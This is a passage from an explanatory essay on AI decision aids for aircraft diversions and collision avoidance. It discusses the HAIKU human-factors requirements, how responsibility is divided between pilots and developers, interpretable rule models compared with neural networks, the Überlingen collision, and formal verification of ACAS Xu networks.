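Speed and workload are also good reasons to automate some tasks. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), an opinion piece about air taxis by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, argues that requiring a person to approve every decision would defeat the purpose of automation and could itself be dangerous. Yi suggests defining in advance which decisions a system may make alone, which need human confirmation and which it may make in an emergency, subject to later review.

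This seems more practical than a complete ban on fixed outcomes. An aircraft could brake for an obstacle or land on its own after its pilot collapsed, but choosing between two airports could still require confirmation. An aircraft on the ground can usually stop while people resolve a disagreement, but one in the air keeps burning fuel, so designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers.

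### The HAIKU requirements

Researchers in HAIKU, the EU-funded project behind the rerouting assistant described earlier, have tried to turn such questions into requirements for designers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) lists 165 of them in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness.

The review covers how to divide tasks without eroding pilots' expertise, how to pass control back and forth, and how to keep the crew and the system working from the same picture of the situation. It recommends explanations in language crews can follow, and realistic simulations in which the AI fails or becomes unavailable. It also says reporting systems will probably need new categories for errors involving AI, and airlines will have to understand how AI affects crew resource management, the training that teaches pilots to work as a team.

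COMBI, a HAIKU prototype that assists with major diversions, can find up to three airports in less than a minute, while crews may take 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable one. The first figure covers only a calculation and the second a whole decision, so the time saved depends on how crews check COMBI's options. If they spent five minutes checking, they would save about six to nine minutes. If they worked out the answer independently, they would gain a second opinion but save no time.

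HAIKU's assistant for sequencing take-offs and landings puts a new sequence into effect if the tower controller does nothing for a short period. A cockpit system designed this way would treat a busy pilot's silence as approval. Pilots would need to know how long they had to object, and the default action would have to be safe if they missed the message.

The researchers applied the requirements to two cockpit prototypes and one control tower prototype, and found that design teams accepted the approach. This suggests that designers can use the requirements, but it doesn't show whether pilots catch more errors with the resulting systems.

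### Can a pilot answer for advice that nobody could examine?

The captain is responsible for the safety of the flight, even with an AI adviser. Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) write in *Training Challenges in Human* that AI may make recommendations but responsibility stays with human operators and organisations. This leaves open how to divide responsibility among them.

Three wrong recommendations show why the same answer won't fit every case:

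- The adviser recommends a runway that is too short, and the display shows its length. The pilots had the information and should have noticed, although the developer should also have prevented the error.
- The adviser favours a company base because of a bias in its training data, but the airport looks reasonable. The crew had no practical way to detect the bias, so most of the responsibility belongs with the organisations that built, approved and introduced the system.
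- The adviser leaves out traffic, as in the Hanover scenario. An experienced pilot might have thought of it, but the developer chose the inputs, and the airline decided how to train its crews. Responsibility is shared.

Another of EASA's teaming objectives, HF-07, concerns poor decisions under time pressure. EASA states there that people can judge a decision only by the information available to the person who made it and the goals that person had to balance. The same principle would be a fair basis for deciding blame, because an investigator who spends months examining a network may find a flaw that no captain could have found in the few minutes available.

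Requiring someone to sign or press "accept" does not solve this problem. Yi points out that a person can be formally responsible but lack the time, information or tools to change what happens. Yi wants accountability to extend from the designers who set a system's objectives to the manufacturer, operator, regulator and human supervisor.

Pilots should answer for ignoring a visible warning or skipping a check they had time to make, because otherwise they might check the AI's advice less carefully. But this does not justify making them fully responsible. Holding them responsible for a hidden flaw cannot help them detect it, and might encourage them to protect themselves from blame instead of protecting the flight.

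ECA and IFALPA similarly warn that if it is unclear whether the pilot or the system is liable, pilots may act to avoid liability even when this conflicts with the best decision. For example, a captain who prefers Airport B might follow the adviser's recommendation of Airport A because rejecting it would look worse in an investigation. This would be over-reliance even if the captain didn't trust the adviser at all.

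Aviation relies on just culture, the principle that organisations should not punish people for honest errors, so that people report them and others can learn. Ziakkas and colleagues warn that just culture becomes more fragile when an algorithm's recommendations seem authoritative or are used to shift blame. An airline that automatically treated every rejected recommendation as a possible pilot error would discourage pilots from disagreeing with the algorithm and from reporting their mistakes honestly.

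Good records can make the division of responsibility fairer. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a pilot saw at any moment. For a diversion, the record would also need to show how long the crew had to decide, which facts they could check and what they had learned in training about the adviser.

Before the adviser enters service, airlines and developers could agree which errors they expect crews to catch, then test in a simulator whether ordinary crews can catch them. If most crews miss a certain kind of error, it would be unreasonable to rely on the captain to catch it or to blame the captain for missing it. If the developer were liable for such errors, it would also have a financial reason to make more of the system checkable.

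## Readable models and narrowly bounded functions as alternatives

Developers can avoid having to explain a black box by building a diversion adviser from rules that people can read, or by limiting a system to a task so narrow that pilots can follow its commands without knowing the reasons. In 2024, EASA noted that most AI projects it saw from industry used machine learning, but that high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the facts and rules themselves.

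### Rules that a computer learns and a person can read

A model can also learn readable rules from examples. As part of the work on DLR's airport adviser, Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026) compared two such models with a neural network in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*. Each model chose one of three airports using seven facts about each airport: distance from the original destination, expected landing performance on its runway, runway margin, crosswind, tailwind, remaining fuel and number of runways.

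The two readable models were learning classifier systems, which hold a collection of if-then rules. In one of them, each rule sets a lower and an upper limit for every input. A simplified, made-up rule for the flight with airports A and B might be:

- IF the runway margin at B is between 600 and 2,000 metres,
- AND the crosswind at B is between 0 and 18 knots,
- AND the fuel left at B is between 40 and 90 minutes,
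- AND the runway margin at A is between 0 and 400 metres,
- THEN choose B.

The rule applies with 900 metres of runway margin, a 16-knot crosswind and 45 minutes of fuel at B, and 300 metres of margin at A. It would not apply in a 19-knot crosswind, however long the runway. A captain who thinks the 18-knot limit is too cautious can see which number to question.

The system finds its rules by a process modelled on evolution. For each training example, it collects the rules that apply and compares their predictions with the right answer. Accurate rules gain fitness. From time to time, the system copies two fit rules, swaps some limits between the copies, shifts other limits at random and deletes weaker rules to make room. When several rules apply to the same case, the fitter ones have more influence on the answer.

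On a graph of two inputs, a pair of limits for each input forms a rectangle. The other rule system uses ellipses, or ellipsoids when there are more than two inputs. A rule applies if:

(x − μ)ᵀ A⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ 1

Here x is the list of inputs, μ is the centre of the ellipsoid, and the matrix A sets its size, shape and tilt. For a made-up rule with two inputs, let w = (crosswind − 12) / 10 and m = (margin − 700) / 500, with crosswind in knots and margin in metres. The condition could then be w² − 1.2wm + m² ≤ 1:

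| Crosswind | Runway margin | Result | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 knots | 1,100 m | 0.51 | Yes |
| 20 knots | 300 m | 2.05 | No |
| 4 knots | 300 m | 0.51 | Yes |
| 4 knots | 1,100 m | 2.05 | No |

This rule sensibly accepts a strong crosswind only if the runway is long, a condition that a single rectangle cannot express. But the rule gives pilots no crosswind limit to look up. It also leaves out the last case, the best of the four, so another rule has to cover it.

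With 21 inputs, a rectangular rule has 42 limits. An ellipsoid rule needs 21 numbers for its centre and 231 for its shape, one for each input and one for each pair of inputs. Quintero Guzman and colleagues themselves call ellipsoid conditions difficult to interpret.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The ellipsoid rules did best and the rectangular rules did worst:

| Model | Overall accuracy | First airport correct | Second airport correct | Third airport correct |
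|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid rules | 86.34% | 86.94% | 87.42% | 85.12% |
| Neural network | 82.20% | 85.69% | 81.72% | 80.82% |
| Rectangular rules | 78.33% | 83.58% | 82.65% | 75.77% |

The last three columns show how often each model was right when the correct answer was the first, second or third airport in the input. An airport's place in the list should make no difference, but the rectangular rules were almost eight points worse when the correct airport came third.

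One rule system outperformed the network, but the one easiest for pilots to read scored about four points lower than the network. The comparison included only one network, a fairly small one with roughly 14,000 weights, so a different design might have changed the ranking.

The data are a bigger problem. They come from an online survey in which 46 pilots, all qualified on the Airbus A320 family, ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. The researchers then combined the 36 airports from those scenarios into new groups of three. The final data set has 7,140 groups, exactly the number of ways to choose three airports from 36.

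Pilots had judged only the original 12 groups, so a formula supplied the remaining answers. It gave each airport in the survey a score based on how many pilots had ranked it first, second and third. For each new group, it found the most similar original scenario and scored the new airports by their resemblance to the old ones. The airport with the highest score counted as the correct answer. A model with 86% accuracy therefore matched the formula's answer 86% of the time.

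The researchers split the 7,140 groups at random into training, validation and test sets. Each airport belongs to 595 groups, and about 400 of those groups would have been in the training set. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can handle familiar airports in new combinations. Keeping some airports out of training altogether would have been a harder and more realistic test.

An earlier study shows how much the data matter. In *Wings of Wisdom*, Djartov, Papenfuß and Wies used the same survey to train ellipsoid rules on 1,000 scenarios, but with a different formula for the answers. Their system was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The same type of model scored about 26 points higher in the later study, a much larger difference than the four points between the ellipsoid rules and the network.

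Agreement with pilots would also not prove that a choice was safe. The survey used deliberately extreme cases, and pilots disagreed on some of them. It described a fully working aircraft and gave no reason for the diversion. A model trained on these answers cannot distinguish a stroke from a brake failure, so it would recommend the same airport for both.

No pilots tried to use the rules in the study, but Quintero Guzman and colleagues plan to test the models with pilots and real flight data. The study shows that a rule-based system can compete with a small network on this data set. It does not show that the rules would help a crew notice a bad recommendation.

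### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether readable models must be less accurate. Some point out that a flexible model can learn combinations of factors that a short list of rules would miss. Others reply that a diversion involves a limited number of measurements with clear meanings, unlike the thousands of pixels in a photograph. Developers can also find and correct mistakes in a readable model, which may make the final system more accurate.

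Djartov (2025), in *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications*, offers evidence for both sides. He generated diversion scenarios with realistic routes, weather, fuel and technical problems, then compared six models. These included XGBoost, which combines many decision trees (thousands in the full version), and a weighted sum, which multiplies each of 19 factors by a fixed weight and adds the results.

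| Model | Correct airport, exact data | Correct airport, medium errors in data | Ranking score, 5 airports | Ranking score, 15 airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, full | 91% | 73% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Neural network | 79% | 66% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| XGBoost, small | 76% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Weighted sum | 74% | 59% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Rule system, large | 71% | 56% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Rule system, 20 rules | 21% | 21% | 0.75 | 0.87 |

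The first two columns show how often a model picked the correct airport out of five. The ranking scores, which use the data with medium errors, also give credit for a top choice that is nearly as good as the best one. A perfect score is 1, and a random order scores 0.50.

When the models had to name one airport, the readable ones performed much worse. The full XGBoost beat the weighted sum by 17 points on exact data, and the system with 20 rules did no better than guessing. When they had to rank the airports instead, the same 20 rules became useful, and with 15 airports they beat the full XGBoost, though they still trailed the neural network. How much performance a readable model loses therefore depends heavily on how developers set the task, but in this comparison there was always some loss.

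These results don't measure safety either, because the correct answers came from a scoring function that Djartov wrote using limits and preferences based on expert knowledge. People can read that function, and it would presumably score 100% on exact data. A learned model is easier to justify when wind and weather reports are uncertain, but errors in the data made every model less accurate except the 20-rule system, which was no better than guessing even without those errors.

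Djartov recommends seriously considering the 20-rule system, but his analysis shows how much the choice depends on judgement. He scored the models on six criteria, including accuracy and interpretability, and tried 10,000 random weightings. When he added up the weighted scores, the neural network ranked first 90% of the time. When he used a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one score is very low, the 20-rule system ranked first 70% of the time and the network only 10%. He also set the interpretability scores himself and gave the network zero.

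Explaining the network afterwards was difficult. Djartov used SHAP, a common tool for estimating Shapley values, and it attributed the rankings almost entirely to facts about the flight, such as its altitude and initial fuel. These facts are the same for every airport in a scenario, so they can't by themselves explain why one airport ranks above another. A different method, which shuffles the values of one input at a time and measures how much worse the model performs, gave more plausible results. A developer who used only SHAP would have had a misleading explanation, despite the method's mathematical basis.

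For an airline, the combined accuracy of the pilot and the adviser matters more than the adviser's accuracy alone. Suppose again that a pilot accepts 97% of right answers and corrects 40% of wrong ones. With an adviser as accurate as the neural network in the 2026 study, the final decision would be right about 87% of the time. To do equally well with the rectangular rules, the pilot would have to correct about 50% of the errors, which seems achievable if the rules make errors easier to see. The weighted sum is 17 points less accurate than the full XGBoost, and to make up that gap the pilot would have to correct 77% of the errors instead of 40%, which is much less likely.

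Nobody has measured how much readable rules improve a pilot's correction rate. Such rules are unlikely to help when a factor is missing altogether, as the traffic at Hanover was in the Munich experiment.

### A command that pilots follow without asking why

Collision avoidance works without any explanation during the flight. Airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), of which the established version is TCAS II. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio, independently of air traffic control, and estimates when each will come closest. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will reach that point in 40 seconds.

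The system first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look out for another aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". According to the FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), this command comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. This reduces the risk of collision 25-fold when both crews comply, according to the letter.

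The system sometimes generates unnecessary alerts, according to EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014). A crew that obeys one usually loses little more than a few hundred feet of altitude, but stopping to judge each command could use up the time left to avoid a collision.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling them, along with a delayed Airbus on another frequency, while his colleague rested. The official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the last minute:

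| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the captain complies |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports the descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
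| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |

In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The crew had received two opposite orders and had no clear rule about which to follow. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found that international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that different countries had given their pilots different advice.

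Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow the system even against a controller's instruction. In 2004, it added that they should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the system's command. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must now follow the command immediately, even if it conflicts with air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

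A clear rule still depends on pilots applying it. Learmount describes another conflict, in which a controller told the crew of a Boeing 767 to climb immediately, just before the aircraft's system commanded a descent. The crew followed the controller and passed an Airbus A319 with only 400 feet of vertical separation.

The Überlingen collision shows that a crew needs to know how the system works, even if it doesn't need the reasons for a particular command. According to the BFU, when the Tupolev crew decided to descend, they did not take into account that the other aircraft had very probably received the opposite command. A pilot who has learned in training that the other aircraft will very probably receive the opposite command knows why descending against a "climb" command is so dangerous, and needs no explanation at the time.

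### From lookup tables to neural networks

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II as rules, whereas its successor, ACAS X, uses computer-optimised tables. Developers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. They assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and the computer works out which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

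For example, a collision might carry a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert a penalty of 10. If the risk of collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.05% with a climb, the average penalty is 50 points for staying silent and 15 for commanding a climb (5 for the remaining risk plus 10 for the alert), so the system commands a climb. When the aircraft are farther apart, the risks might be 0.05% and 0.01%. The average penalty is then 5 points for staying silent and 11 for commanding a climb, so the system stays silent. People choose the penalties and can debate them, even though nobody could read the whole table.

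ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), both it and TCAS II meet the European requirement, and the related Xo was the only other ACAS X system approved in Europe at the time. ACAS Xu, a version for drones, can command weak or strong turns to the left or right, or report no conflict. Its tables take up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the tables in about three megabytes.

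The compression replaced a table in which engineers could look up values with a set of black-box neural networks. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The networks are small by current standards and became a popular test for formal verification, in which researchers try to prove that a statement holds for every input in a range instead of testing examples.

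The two-unit network that ranked airports A and B shows how such a proof works. Suppose we want to prove that B, with 45 minutes of fuel and 900 metres of margin, scores higher than A's 5.5 at every crosswind up to 15 knots. If c is the crosswind in tens of knots, unit 2 computes 6c − 9, which is never above zero in this range, so it outputs zero. B's score is then 9 − 2c, which is lowest at 15 knots, where it is 6.0, so B scores higher than A at all of the infinitely many crosswinds in the range. For a larger network, a program has to work through the possible combinations of units that are on or off, ruling out as many as it can at once.

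### What the proofs showed

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports that verification found regions in which an ACAS Xu network was completely safe and inputs for which a small change led to wrong advice. Experts on the system confirmed these errors but, according to *DeepSafe* (2017), considered them borderline cases of little importance.

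Other faults were more widespread. For example, a network should never rate "no conflict" as the worst of its five options when another aircraft is far away and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this requirement. An ordinary verification program stops at the first violation it finds. The researchers instead estimated the number of violations and found at least 23,547 in one network, counting inputs to three decimal places. These violations would not necessarily lead to collisions, because at that distance there is still time for better advice.

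Researchers have to verify the whole encounter to find out whether aircraft would collide, because each command changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. A network could give commands that are each defensible on their own and still alternate between left and right until it was too late to turn.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified that two simplified neural network systems, inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and Xu, were safe. But Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that networks trained to imitate the lookup tables of an early ACAS Xu prototype were not. They worked backwards from collisions to check whether the aircraft could have started from a safe position. Their assumptions of perfect sensors, instant compliance with its advice and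 another aircraft that only flew straight all favoured the system. Evidence that a lookup table is safe therefore doesn't show that a network imitating it is safe.

Verification could catch some errors in a diversion adviser. An engineer could require that it never rank an airport whose runway is too short above one whose runway is long enough. A verification program would then find the error with Airport C even if nobody had thought of that airport. But the engineer has to think of the requirement, and nobody can write "recommends the best airport" as a formula without first deciding what makes an airport best.

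### Could a diversion adviser earn the same obedience?

Collision avoidance meets several conditions that an open-ended diversion adviser does not:

| | Collision avoidance | Open-ended diversion adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Other aircraft that come too close | Illness, fire, lost fuel, bad weather, a closed airport and others |
| Possible answers | A few changes to the flight path | Any airport within reach |
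| Testing | Simulations show how far apart the aircraft passed | Experts may disagree about the right airport |
| Procedure | Follow the command at once | Compare the options and decide |
| Cost of an unnecessary command | Usually a brief change of altitude | A landing at the wrong airport, possibly with new risks |

Airlines could meet the condition about procedure by ordering crews to accept the adviser's first choice, but such an order makes sense only if the other conditions hold. In the Munich experiment, it would have sent all the pilots with recommendations to Hanover, despite the traffic there. If many aircraft bound for Hamburg had carried the same adviser, the order could itself have caused that congestion. Collision avoidance systems, by contrast, coordinate their commands.

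More testing would not close the gap either. Even with millions of simulated diversions, developers would still need a formula or a panel of pilots to decide which airport was right for each one.

Developers could instead choose parts of the diversion problem that resemble collision avoidance. *A Fuzzy-based Site Selection Framework for Emergency Landings of Commercial Aircraft*, by Rahman, Zammit and Gauci, deals only with an aircraft that has lost all thrust. An aircraft that glides 15 kilometres for every kilometre of height it loses can travel at most 150 kilometres from an altitude of 10 kilometres, and less if it turns or faces a headwind. That leaves few places to land and little time to compare them. The method uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the runway is long" can be partly true, so people can still write and read the rules.

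Even in this case, a crew should not have to obey the system unconditionally, because its data might not show that a runway is closed. But the crew would have only a few sites to check, and engineers could test in a simulator whether the aircraft can reach each one and stop there. If a passenger had a stroke with six airports within range, the adviser would have to go back to presenting facts and options for the captain to weigh.
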